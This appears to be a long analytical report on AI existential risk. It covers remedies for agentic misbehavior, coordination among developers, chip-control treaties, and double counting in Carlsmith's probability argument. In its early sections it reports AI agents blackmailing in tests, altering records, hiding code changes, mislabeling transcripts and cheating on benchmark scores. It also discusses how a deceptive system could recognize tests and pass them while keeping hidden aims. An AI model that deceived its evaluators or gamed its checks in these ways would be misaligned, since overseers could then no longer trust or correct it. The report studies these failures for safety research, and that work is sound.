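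Training on situations very similar to the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than later Claude models in situations unlike those it had trained on. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much overall.

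Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice worked better, though these conversations look quite different from the tests, where the AI itself is tempted. They produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth as much material, and the resulting model did better on a broader audit. The quality of the reasoning mattered most. Misbehavior was about 1% when Claude rewrote each answer in a final step to fit Anthropic's published principles, and 19% without that step.

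Kutasov and colleagues also had evidence about the cause. They concluded that Anthropic's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversation, so a model acting on its own with software tools relied on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. If so, training that filled this gap should help even without examples of blackmail, and it did. Adding tools to the safety exercises substantially reduced the misbehavior, though no exercise required using them. Stories about AI systems behaving well also substantially reduced it, and the gains from such material lasted through later training. These results are stronger evidence that the training addressed the cause than a low blackmail rate is, though Anthropic was testing its own products.

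Even after this progress, Anthropic researchers who explored a wider range of simulated jobs found agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabeling a transcript. These failures show how much the blackmail tests had left out, but they may have other causes, so they don't prove that the earlier fix was superficial.

AI systems may also make good fixes easier to find. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, set AI agents to work on ten faults in small models, including deception, power-seeking and flattery. The agents proposed training methods, tried them and kept improving their scores on three to five public tests for each fault. For all ten faults, the best method improved on the untreated model's score on a separate test that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times as large,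 and nearly always when an AI auditor tried to provoke misbehavior in conversation.

When the agents worked on only one test for a fault, the improvement did not carry over to the unseen tests. This makes the main result more convincing, because it shows that the unseen tests could expose a fix that was too narrow. It also suggests training against several forms of a fault and holding at least one back for testing.

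The agents themselves sometimes aimed at the score. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, ten of which involved training material that imitated the format of a test. None of these imitations reached the top three in its group. In a further trial, an agent treated an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for all ten faults at once. The treated model scored 65% on a conversational audit, close to the released model's 72%. The agent was trying to improve the score on that same audit, so the result is weaker evidence than success on an unseen test. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made the larger models better at recognizing tests, which addresses the problem in the third row of the developer's table.

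They acknowledge that their tests only approximate behavior in real use, and that they did not check whether the gains would survive extensive later training on other tasks. Work by He and colleagues found that many ordinary fixes hold up poorly under such training. Both results could be right, since a fix can work in many new situations and still wear off as developers train the model to do other things.

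A fix can also reduce one fault and worsen another. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) studied methods that train a model to respond consistently. These methods reduced cheating for reward in 63% of comparisons, but reduced flattery in only 25% and usually increased it. If a model already tends to flatter, making it more consistent may make it flatter more reliably.

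### Evidence that would separate the two

A developer who wants to know which kind of fix she has should look where a surface fix and a true fix would behave differently. The experiments suggest several places:

- **Unfamiliar situations.** She can test the system on tasks that share the suspected cause but look nothing like the training examples.
- **Traces of the original fault.** She can add features of the material that produced the misbehavior, as Dubiński and colleagues did with the sea and with code formatting.
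- **Later training.** She can train a copy on unrelated work and see whether the fault returns.
- **The cause itself.** If she thinks she knows why the fault arose, she can change only that and see whether the fault goes away.

The last check is the hardest to arrange but the most informative. Researchers know the cause of a fault they planted, but they have to guess the cause of one that appears during ordinary training, and a wrong guess may lead them to test the wrong situations.

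These checks work best on systems that are not trying to pass them. The models in these experiments mostly misbehaved because of what their training had or had not covered. Carlsmith points out that a deceptive system would have a reason to make people think they had solved deception. If it could tell that an unfamiliar task was another test, it would behave well there too, and the 20% in the developer's table would rise toward 95%. Examining a system's internal workings could help, because good behavior alone would not be enough to pass, but researchers cannot yet reliably identify a model's aims this way.

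For today's systems, it may matter more that companies have little commercial reason to keep testing a problem that already looks solved. Anthropic found the better fix only because its researchers kept testing after they had a model that almost never blackmailed anyone. A competitor that stopped at the first good score could report much the same result on the blackmail test.

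## Whether every developer must be corrected or only the leading ones

Anthropic's better remedy for blackmail fixed only its own models. Correction is much harder if every company that can build a dangerous system must find such a remedy and keep it working than if one careful company's success can protect everyone. Economists have studied the same difference in public goods such as clean air and disease control, which benefit even people who did nothing to provide them.

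### How separate efforts combine

Economists traditionally assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of what everyone contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, examined other rules, including the weakest-link rule, under which only the smallest contribution counts, and the best-shot rule, under which only the largest does. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with a city's walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined work, every builder's effort adds to the city's safety. If attackers will climb over the wall at its lowest point, the city's safety depends on the builder who does the least. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the builder who does the most.

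Barrett's *Why cooperate?* sorts international problems in much the same way. One country, or a small group, could deflect an asteroid on behalf of the rest. Climate change depends on everyone's emissions together, and polio disappears only when every country has got rid of it. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, points out that the world could deal with warming without Monaco and Montenegro, which emit too little to affect the climate much, but could not eradicate polio without them. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) draw on climate change, nuclear safety and global health to ask whether it helps to think of AI safety as a public good. Those fields don't all follow the same rule, so whether every AI developer must be corrected depends largely on which field AI resembles.

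In a weakest-link problem, the least careful participant sets the outcome. Hirshleifer showed that people fall less far short of the ideal effort in such problems than when efforts add up, because nobody can slack off and rely on others to make up the difference. He thought this explained why disasters bring out so much unselfish behavior. A developer that believed its own failure would kill everyone, itself included, would have a similar reason to take care.

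Problems arise when companies differ in how much they care about safety. Suppose that each unit of safety effort removes the same share of the remaining risk. In suitable units, a self-interested company stops when the chance of failure equals the cost of one more unit divided by the value it places on success. That ratio might be 5% for a careful company and 40% for a careless one. If their efforts add up, the careful company makes all the effort and the system is 95% reliable. Under the weakest-link rule, where the lowest effort determines reliability, the system is 60% reliable, and the careful company gains nothing by doing more than the careless one. It would do better to spend the extra money raising the other company's standards, perhaps by giving away its safety methods.

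Varian also found that adding participants whose costs differ makes a system more reliable if efforts add up, since a newcomer may be the most conscientious so far, and less reliable under the weakest-link rule, since a newcomer may be the least conscientious.

### Which rule fits AI

AI Impacts (2016) used Barrett's scheme to classify different parts of the AI problem. It classed the technical work of making a very powerful system safe as a best-shot problem, since one country's solution would serve everyone. It classed avoiding a race, or a grab for the benefits, as a matter of mutual restraint, like not using nuclear weapons. It assumed that governments would lead AI development, which so far they have not.

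A published safety method reduces the risk only from systems whose developers use it. Carlsmith expects that safe methods may cost money or make a system less capable, and researchers call this penalty an alignment tax. If the tax is close to zero, nearly every developer will adopt the best method, so the outcome depends on the most successful safety effort. If the tax is high, the outcome may depend on the developer least willing to accept it.

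Careful developers might also defend everyone else. Varian's paper includes a model of an attacker and a defender, in which the chance of failure depends on the difference between their efforts. If effort is less of a burden for the defender, relative to what it stands to lose, than it is for the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker has the advantage, the defender has to make its greatest effort and the attacker still keeps attacking. In the first case, a few strong defenders can make up for many careless developers. An alignment tax makes the second case more likely, because it would fall on the defenders' own systems. The model also assumes that the attacker gives up when attacking becomes too much of a burden, and a misaligned system with thousands of copies might lose very little by trying.

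Defenses against power-seeking AI may have to work every time. Carlsmith compares a power-seeking system to an engineered virus that has escaped from a laboratory and gets harder to contain as it spreads. Bridges and planes became safe through many failures, each of which did limited damage. A facility storing a virus that might kill nearly everyone would need to be able to survive a nuclear attack. Bridges don't have to meet that standard. He finds the safety records of high-security biology laboratories, nuclear plants and weapons facilities "very far from comforting". If AI failures are like plane crashes, it is enough for most developers to be careful and for all of them to learn from accidents. If they are like the virus, safety depends more on the least careful developer than on the average one.

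### From three developers to thirty

Suppose each developer has a 95% chance of correcting its own systems in time, and each succeeds or fails independently. If a single uncorrected failure is fatal, all of them have to succeed. The chance of that is 0.95³, or 86%, for three developers and 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, for ten. For ten developers to have a 95% chance of all succeeding, each would need a 99.5% chance.

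This is harsher than Hirshleifer's rule, under which a chain of ten equally strong links is as strong as any one of them. Here each developer can also fail by chance, so the number of developers matters as well as the weakest one. The weakest still matters most. If nine developers each have a 99% chance of success and the tenth has 60%, all ten succeed 55% of the time. Making the nine perfect would raise that only to 60%, while bringing the tenth up to 90% would raise it to 82%.

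Independence is a strong assumption, because developers use similar methods. Suppose there is a 4% chance that a method they all rely on is flawed, in which case all of them fail, and that otherwise each has about a 1% chance of failing for its own reasons. Each developer still succeeds 95% of the time, but all ten succeed together 86% of the time, compared with 60% under independence. Shared methods therefore make it less likely that any developer fails, but far more likely that all of them fail at once, leaving nobody with a sound system to defend with.

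The assumption that any failure is fatal matters even more. In the table, the 95% figure and the independence assumption stay the same, and only what happens after a developer fails changes.

| What happens after a developer fails | 3 developers | 10 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure is fatal | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| Others contain half of all failures | 93% | 78% | 47% |
| Others contain four failures in five | 97% | 90% | 74% |
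| The world survives one failure but not two | 99% | 91% | 55% |

*Chance of avoiding catastrophe, if each developer has a 95% chance of correcting its own systems*

With ten developers, containing four out of five failures cuts the risk from 40% to 10%. To get a similar cut through prevention, each developer would have to raise its chance of success from 95% to 99%. The last row shows a limit to defense. People who can handle only one emergency at a time are fairly safe with ten developers, but with thirty there is a good chance of a second emergency.

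### Many careless builders or a few powerful ones

Carlsmith expects that once some developers can build dangerous systems, more and more will be able to unless somebody works to prevent it. Even if most are responsible, some will be overconfident about their own systems, or will work where laws and markets do little to punish failure. He compares this to the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Similarly, the first company to deploy a doubtful system will tend to be one that underestimated the danger. If ten developers each independently have a 10% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them will.

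Companies that spend less on safety may improve their systems faster, which would leave the least cautious developers with the most powerful AI. Carlsmith doesn't treat this as inevitable, because responsible developers may have more money and talent. He also acknowledges that the same abstract reasoning applies to many industries, where the safety record has to be checked case by case.

Eli Lifland, who also reviewed the report, thought that even Carlsmith had given the point too little weight. Carlsmith's premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular system, or group of systems, is to disempower humanity. Lifland wanted them to ask how likely the world is to reach a state where nobody deploys such a system. He compared this to a strategy board game, in which players aim for positions that will probably win. Such a state might combine an agreement among the major developers to slow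 down, weaker AI systems that monitor for dangerous ones, and a great deal of safety research. Carlsmith agreed that his report could have stressed the need for such a state, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would raise too many other questions, such as human misuse of well-behaved AI.

An anonymous reviewer took the opposite view. This reviewer found Carlsmith's comparison with climate change misleading, because far more people and companies can emit carbon than will be able to build such systems. The reviewers' probabilities show how differently the same worry can enter the argument:

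| | Premise 4: more than $1 trillion of damage | Premise 5: correction fails | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 26% |
| Lifland | 90% | 80% | 72% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 10% | 90% | 9% |

The anonymous reviewer was much more pessimistic than Carlsmith about premise 5. The reviewer was optimistic only about the earlier stage, expecting warnings and society's reactions to prevent the large failures.

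The objection is correct that very few organizations can afford to train the most advanced models. But a small number of developers is reassuring only if each one matters about as little as a small emitter such as Monaco, rather than as much as an escaped virus. A reckless developer has more to fear from its own mistake than an emitter does, but Carlsmith points out that each deployment may carry so little risk that its owner ignores it, even though the risks from many deployments add up.

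More people can use a dangerous model than can build one. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download, run and modify that open-weight model. A closed model stays on its owner's computers, so the owner can refuse requests, watch for misuse and switch it off.

### How far behind the followers are

The best open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, and several groups have measured the gap by how long ago closed models reached the same level. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, so the figures also give a rough idea of how far Chinese developers trail American ones.

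| Source | What it compared | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, earlier reading | Overall capability | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Overall capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The overall figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute measured hacking ability and found that the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The October figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, is for GLM-5.3, a later model than GLM-5.2 from the same company, Z.ai.

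Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported the institute's result in August, but the evidence of catching up is mixed. The gap in hacking narrowed by AISI's measure, but Epoch AI's estimate of the overall gap grew from three months to four, and its October figure for hacking is at the upper end of AISI's range. In a joint British and American government test, the Chinese model Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive hacking, according to The Decoder. It also helped with the attacks without objecting.

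These lags are measured from one release to another. Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, so the leaders' real lead is probably longer. Incidents can also happen without any follower catching up, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal tests.

A lag gives people advance notice. If a leading company finds that its new model can break into hospital networks unaided, an open model will probably have the same ability within several months, and anyone will be able to remove its safeguards. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the shrinking gap gives defenders less time to prepare. In the earlier example, officials who already knew of a problem needed 14 months to agree and act, or 3 if they had prepared, so a lag of four to seven months is enough only for those who had prepared.

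The lag also means fewer developers need correcting at first. If two companies have a dangerous ability and each has an independent 95% chance of correcting its systems, the chance that both succeed is 90%. Once eight others catch up, with the same odds, the chance that all ten succeed is 60%. People could use the lag to strengthen defenses, so that a later failure is less likely to be fatal.

Leaders who stop to do safety work use up their lead unless the followers stop too. But followers may depend partly on the leaders. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, may help explain Kimi K3's uneven results. If followers learn a lot this way, they would also slow down when the leaders paused, and leaders with a measured lead of six months could pause for longer than that before the followers caught up.

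### Control of computing hardware

Aschenbrenner hoped to solve the problem of many actors by controlling the computers they need. He thought whoever had the most computing power would be the most powerful, so he proposed stopping chip shipments by force. An AI system trying to take over would need most, or at least a large fraction, of the world's computing power, and he asked why people would let it have that much.

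Carlsmith agreed that focusing on computing power helps people track the largest projects. But a dangerous system could buy or hack more computers, persuade people to provide them, or improve its own software so that it needed fewer. Controlling most of the chips also helps people less if they can't build aligned systems to run on them.

Chips are probably the best point of control for preventing new developers from training dangerous models, because training needs thousands of specialized chips and few companies can make them. Controlling chips is much less effective at stopping people from running a model that is already public.

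### A treaty for every country

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed plan for controlling chips worldwide in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It includes a draft treaty to postpone AI that is much smarter than humans at every mental task, perhaps for decades. They argue that a halt has to cover every country. If the United States stopped alone, they estimate, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

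Their treaty would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, a trillion trillion. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The limit is strict, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as many calculations. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and they would take about two years to reach the limit if each did 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second.

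Better algorithms get more ability out of the same number of calculations, so they would undermine any fixed limit on computation. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research that leads toward superintelligence. They admit that their treaty would sacrifice useful AI, end the United States' lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some openings for authoritarian control. They think it would work technically if governments adopted it now, but see no political will for it yet. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September 2026 falls far short of such a treaty.

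Others think a coalition of leading countries or companies would be enough. In one version of this view, the leaders' aligned systems would defend everyone, as a single country might deflect an asteroid. Scher and colleagues reject this version because they think nobody knows how to build such systems. But they accept another, in which a coalition led by the United States and China persuades other countries to join, by offering them access to AI for permitted uses or by imposing sanctions, and suppresses any remaining projects if necessary. They want worldwide coverage but think two governments could bring about most of it.

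The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. They differ mainly on whether the leaders will have aligned systems, and whether a coalition could pressure everyone else without provoking a conflict. A forecaster who doubts both should assume that every developer must be corrected, while one who is confident of either should worry mainly about the leaders.

### Companies within countries

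A government can raise standards for every company in its territory, so ten companies in one well-regulated country may be easier to correct than three companies in three countries. Varian's analysis suggests that the law should set a standard of care and make only those who fall short of it pay. Each party then does best by meeting the standard as long as the others do. Making whoever causes a failure compensate the other party does not work well in a weakest-link problem, because everyone's care is needed and a party that expects full compensation has no reason to take care. No court could compensate anyone after an existential catastrophe, so for the worst risks a government would have to enforce the standard beforehand, by inspecting or licensing developers.

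Developers can respond to regulation by moving. Barrett lists the reflagging of ships, where owners register them in a country with lax rules, as a weakest-link problem. An AI company could similarly open an office abroad or rent computers there. A large data center is hard to move, but a company can copy a finished model to another country in hours. How much this weakens regulation depends on whether the lax country has the chips and the skilled people, and whether the company can still sell to customers in the strict one.

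Trade rules can make staying out of an agreement expensive. Anomaly credits the Montreal Protocol's success partly to its trade sanctions, which applied once enough countries had signed and hurt outsiders more as membership grew. The sanctions also assured members that others would bear the same costs. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change bound only 38 wealthy countries, which left more than 150 others free to benefit from their efforts. Anomaly cautions that treaty design doesn't fully explain the different results, since fossil fuels had no cheap substitutes. Giving up frontier AI may be more like giving up fossil fuels than giving up the ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol.

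Export controls on chips could serve the same purpose as the Montreal Protocol's trade sanctions, because the chip supply chain is so concentrated. Used alone, they may put a rival country further behind, but they don't make its developers more careful, and they can't recall a model that is already available to download. A country that expects others to keep it behind also has less reason to let their inspectors in.

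Chips would be easier for inspectors to monitor than research. Scher and colleagues propose finding chips by combining sales records, electricity data, intelligence work and surprise inspections. Inspectors would then need regular physical access to check whether the chips were training new models or only running old ones, at least until manufacturers could build in tamper-resistant monitors. Forbidden research might leave no trace except in people's notes and conversations, so the treaty relies on interviews and whistleblowers to detect it.

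Imperfect verification would still be useful. If inspectors found and stopped four out of five hidden projects in time, the chance of avoiding catastrophe with ten developers would rise from 60% to 90%, the same effect as the containment in the third row of the developer table. Scher and colleagues warn that verification will become harder the longer governments wait, as chips spread and more companies learn to make them.

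## Counting the same optimism twice

A forecaster who expects careful companies, inspections or treaties to reduce the danger has to decide which of Carlsmith's premises this should affect. When Carlsmith explains his own probabilities, he considers people's reactions under three premises: premise 3 (safe systems are much harder to build than tempting unsafe ones), premise 4 (deployed systems cause more than $1 trillion of damage) and premise 5 (the correction premise).

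### Carlsmith's reasons for premises 3 to 5

Carlsmith gives premise 3 a probability of 40%. Much of his doubt is technical. For example, he thinks that training systems strongly against any visible power-seeking might help a lot. The rest concerns how people would respond, including pressure from regulation, liability and a possible backlash. He also expects ordinary testing to expose many problems unless a system actively deceives its testers, and he expects people to watch for deception.

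He gives premise 4 a probability of 65%, and three considerations account for most of the other 35%. He expects a good number of warning shots before any very large failure, so the premise can be true only if people respond to them inadequately. The systems' aims may be too short-term, or their abilities too limited, to do so much harm. Market pressure, regulation, self-interest and concern for others also give people strong reasons to prevent such damaging mistakes. He doesn't go lower than 65% because developers vary widely in caution and countries have cooperated poorly on climate change.

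He gives premise 5 a probability of 40%. He sees a very big difference between a trillion dollars of damage and the disempowerment of humanity. The world might start responding effectively after that much damage, though he thinks things would already look dire.

Regulation and the fear of a costly failure therefore count against both premise 3 and premise 4. People's reactions to earlier failures count against premise 4, and their reactions to a trillion-dollar failure count against premise 5. This may be correct, or it may be double counting, which means lowering the probability of two or more premises for one reason as if it were several independent reasons.

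### New chances and reasons already used

Suppose a tenant wants to know how likely she is to die in a fire. Her building has smoke alarms and sprinklers, and there is a fire station nearby. She would die only if all three failed, so she is right to count each of them. But the landlord maintains both the alarms and the sprinklers, and a landlord who neglects one may well neglect the other. So if she imagines a fire in which the alarms failed, she should trust the sprinklers less. The fire station doesn't depend on the landlord, so she can trust it as much as before.

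The people who respond to dangerous AI also change, from mostly company managers at premise 3 to regulators at premise 4 and governments and armed forces at premise 5. A government that passed a weak liability law might still act forcefully after a trillion dollars of damage.

Carlsmith gave an example of such a late reaction in his reply to Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He imagined an AI system that crashes the financial system and tries to kill everyone with a biological weapon, but kills only 50 million people before others stop it by turning off the entire internet. He could readily imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centers after that. Soares agreed that such an event might change people's minds, but predicted that it wouldn't happen because the range of AI capability that would allow it is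 too narrow.

A forecaster can test a reason for optimism by asking whether she would still believe it if she learned that the previous premise was true. "Companies won't risk a lawsuit" is less convincing once companies have risked one. She could still believe that "governments act when the damage is enormous", because the damage was not yet enormous at that stage.

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that society is competent, meaning that companies, regulators and governments generally notice problems with AI and act on them. She thinks each of the three premises is much less likely if society is competent.

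| | If society is competent | If it is not | Average | Probability given the earlier premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise 3 | 20% | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Premise 4 | 40% | 90% | 65% | 77.5% |
| Premise 5 | 10% | 70% | 40% | 62% |
| All three multiplied | 0.8% | 37.8% | 10.4% | 19.3% |

The averages match Carlsmith's figures, and multiplying them gives 10.4%. To see why that is wrong, imagine 1,000 possible worlds, 500 with a competent society and 500 without. Premise 3 is true in 100 of the worlds with a competent society and 300 of the others. Only 25% of those 400 worlds have a competent society, so the forecaster can no longer use 50%. Premise 4 is then true in 40 of the 100 and 270 of the 300, which is 310 out of 400, or 77.5%. Worlds with a competent society are now 13% of the 310. Premise 5 is true in 4 of the 40 and 189 of the 270, which is 193 out of 310, or 62%.

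All three premises are true in 193 worlds out of 1,000, or 19.3%. Multiplying this by the probabilities of Carlsmith's other premises (65%, 80% and 95%) gives a total risk of 9.5% instead of 5.1%. Using the averages gives the lower figure because it keeps the chance of a competent society at 50% at every step, even after two failures that a competent society would probably have avoided.

The example still counts the response three times in the competent worlds, where doing so is legitimate. People in those worlds get three chances to prevent a catastrophe, and the chance that all three fail is only 0.8%. If competence helped only at premise 5, that chance would be 60% × 90% × 10%, or 5.4%.

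This example illustrates the error but does not show that Carlsmith made it. He defined his 65% and 40% as conditional on the earlier premises. He also wrote that the chance of a high-impact failure goes up a lot once he assumes premises 2 and 3, so he had evidently made some adjustment. If he had adjusted fully, raising his numbers again would make the estimate too high. But Carlsmith also wrote that a known danger of this kind of argument is the difficulty of imagining that earlier premises are true. He told Soares that he was thinking of revising premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds with full disempowerment might overlap more than he had allowed. His later estimate of more than 10% is close to the 9.5% here, but he did not attribute the increase to this correction.

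The size of the error depends on how strongly competence affects the premises. In every row below, the three averages are still 40%, 65% and 40%, and society still has a 50% chance of being competent.

| Effect of competence | Premises 3, 4 and 5 if competent | Premises 3, 4 and 5 if not | All three true | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40%, 65%, 40% | 40%, 65%, 40% | 10.4% | 5.1% |
| Small | 30%, 55%, 30% | 50%, 75%, 50% | 11.9% | 5.9% |
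| Large, as above | 20%, 40%, 10% | 60%, 90%, 70% | 19.3% | 9.5% |
| Nearly total | 0%, 30%, 0% | 80%, 100%, 80% | 32% | 15.8% |

Even the strongest shared cause couldn't push the total above about 20% with these averages, because premise 3 is true only 40% of the time. Double counting could therefore make an estimate like Carlsmith's too low by a factor of almost four at worst, which isn't enough to explain the whole gap between his 5% and Soares's 77%.

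Premise 3 can also come true when society is competent. A careful company might release a system that used deception to pass every test anyone knew how to run. A forecaster who thinks premise 3 would most likely come true this way learns less about people's competence by assuming it. She does learn that the system is good at deception, which is a separate reason to raise her probabilities for premises 4 and 5.

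### Where the reviewers put their optimism

Open Philanthropy asked outside reviewers of Carlsmith's report for their own probabilities. The table shows seven sets of numbers for the three premises, ordered from the lowest product to the highest. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, is the only reviewer in the table this report has not already mentioned.

| | Premise 3 | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | All three |
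|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garfinkel | 15% | 50% | 30% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 65% | 20% | 5% |
| Anonymous reviewer | 80% | 10% | 90% | 7% |
| Carlsmith | 40% | 65% | 40% | 10% |
| Nanda | 70% | 63% | 64% | 28% |
| Lifland | 75% | 90% | 80% | 54% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 90% | 95% | 64% |

The anonymous reviewer and Aschenbrenner reach similar products by different routes. The reviewer put nearly all of the optimism about warnings and society's reactions into premise 4. If a trillion dollars of damage happened anyway, the warnings and reactions had evidently not worked, so the reviewer had little optimism left to apply to premise 5. The reviewer's estimates therefore avoid counting the same optimism twice.

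Aschenbrenner accepted Carlsmith's figures for premises 3 and 4 and lowered only the one for premise 5. He claimed only that people would stop AI from taking over after a disaster on the scale of climate change, not necessarily that such a disaster was less likely. He contrasted climate change, which people have let continue, with the Nazis, whom they united to stop. If people neglect moderate threats but fight extreme ones, their failure to prevent the harm in premise 4 is little evidence that they would fail at premise 5, so this part of his optimism is a separate reason to lower that figure.

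His evidence from society's caution about new technology is weaker. A society as cautious as the one that paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine should have stopped AI long before it did a trillion dollars of damage, so a forecaster who assumes premise 4 has to suppose either that AI is an exception or that people are less cautious than the vaccine case suggests. The numbers he accepted from Carlsmith also included a discount for regulation and backlash, so if he used a general belief in caution again at premise 5, it would lower his estimates for all three premises.

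Aschenbrenner handled a similar problem at premise 6 more carefully. He thought people would fight hardest against the worst systems, so an AI that took over would more likely have slightly wrong goals than terrible ones. Many of these mild takeovers would not be catastrophes. He did not count most of them as disempowerment at premise 5, and said that his 50% for premise 6 would otherwise have been lower.

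Suppose that, given premise 4, serious takeovers have a 20% chance and mild ones another 10%, and that half of the serious takeovers and none of the mild ones are existential catastrophes. He could count only serious takeovers and multiply 20% by 50%, or count all takeovers and multiply 30% by 33%. Both give 10%. Multiplying 20% by 33% would discount for the mild takeovers twice and give less than 7%.

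Carlsmith disagreed with the underlying claim. He thought that in most worlds where premises 1 to 5 are true, people would badly want to stop the takeover but be unable to. The two views differ on which worlds remain after several failures, so they lead to very different probabilities for the last premise.

Some of the optimism in the table is about technology rather than human responses. Garfinkel's 15% for premise 3 partly reflects his view that developers may find it easy in practice to select systems that don't seek power. Technical optimism can also be counted twice. A forecaster who lowers her probability for premise 3 because researchers will probably learn to build safe systems easily can't use the same expectation to lower her probability for premise 5, since that estimate already assumes they didn't.

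Kokotajlo thought that much of the optimism about AI depends on, or is at least correlated with, expecting warning shots, and saw many ways the world might not get suitable ones. Nanda suggested making warning shots an explicit separate variable. Their numbers differ greatly, but both noticed that a single expectation, that AI will fail visibly before it fails disastrously, was affecting several premises at once.

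### Long arguments and hidden causes

Soares thought any argument with many steps is prone to this kind of mistake. People who want to look reasonably uncertain tend to choose numbers not far from 50%. At 50% each, six steps multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.5%, and three multiply to 1 in 8, or 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. He called this the multi-stage fallacy.

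His example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In 2015 Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican presidential nomination. A 50% chance at each stage gave Trump about a 2% chance overall, but he won. Whatever helped a candidate survive the early stages, such as a talent for getting attention, would probably help him in the later ones too. Soares similarly argued that a world where the first one or two surprising premises have come true probably contains some underlying force that makes the others likely.

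Soares also noticed himself counting the same optimism twice. He estimated 77% for Carlsmith's argument using three steps, but 69% when he quickly assigned numbers to all six.

Carlsmith replied that some claims really do need many separate things to go right or wrong, and these should get a tiny probability. An example is someone winning the lottery and then, on New Year's Day, being hit by lightning while a shark is eating them. He thought a good argument should identify whatever links its premises and make it a separate premise. In Silver's case, he suggested asking how likely it was that Trump was a really effective campaigner.

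He named three possible links for AI: a fast or concentrated takeoff, "general civilizational incompetence", and the possibility that Eliezer Yudkowsky is right about things in general. The last connects the forecaster's beliefs rather than the events themselves. How hard it is to align an AI system has little to do with how well governments respond, but Yudkowsky is pessimistic about both, so a forecaster who finds that Yudkowsky was right about alignment has a reason to trust him more about governments.

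Carlsmith explains his disagreement with Soares by saying that he put more weight on favorable outcomes for many different factors, including the ease of alignment, the speed of takeoff, society's competence and people's ability to correct AI systems. He therefore gave a substantial chance of being false to premises that Soares was more than 90% sure were true, "and this adds up." It should add up for factors that are independent of each other, but society's competence and people's ability to correct AI systems probably aren't.

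He also pointed out that incompetence can make people safer, because they may distrust strange technology or overreact to small accidents, as they did with nuclear power and self-driving cars. A badly informed, nervous public might keep a dangerous product off the market for foolish reasons and still be unable to handle an emergency. The worked example leaves this out by treating competence as a single yes-or-no variable, so it probably overstates how strongly the premises are correlated.

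### Counting incompetence twice

A pessimist can make the same mistake in reverse. In an example Soares gave, humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment turns out to be pretty easy, and researchers approach it seriously and competently. If someone assigns these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, multiplying them gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said that these weren't his own numbers.

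The first and third requirements may have a common cause. A society that slowed AI down to gain 20 years would probably also encourage careful research. If every world that gets the 20 years also has good researchers, the chance of survival is 50% × 75%, or 37.5%. Multiplying all three probabilities as if they were independent counts the same doubt about society twice and makes survival look less likely than it is.

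Carlsmith separately objected that humanity might survive without all three. For example, a less competent group of researchers might solve an easy version of the problem, or people might manage with fewer than 20 years. Both objections raise the estimate, and a forecaster can accept either one without the other.

Pessimists can also double count within an argument for catastrophe. Suppose someone is certain that society is incompetent and assigns the three premises 60%, 90% and 70%, which multiply to about 38%. She then reflects that a trillion dollars of damage would show how incompetent people are, and raises premise 5 from 70% to 90%, which brings the product to about 49%. She has no basis for the increase, because her 70% already assumed incompetence. The damage would be evidence for her only if she had been unsure whether society was incompetent.

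Soares mentioned the world's response to Covid when explaining why companies would release unsafe systems, and again when explaining why people would waste a warning. It was reasonable to use it both times, since each failure in an argument for catastrophe makes incompetence more likely. But Covid is still a single piece of evidence, so if it is a poor guide to how people would react to an AI failure, as some of his readers argued, both of his estimates should fall.

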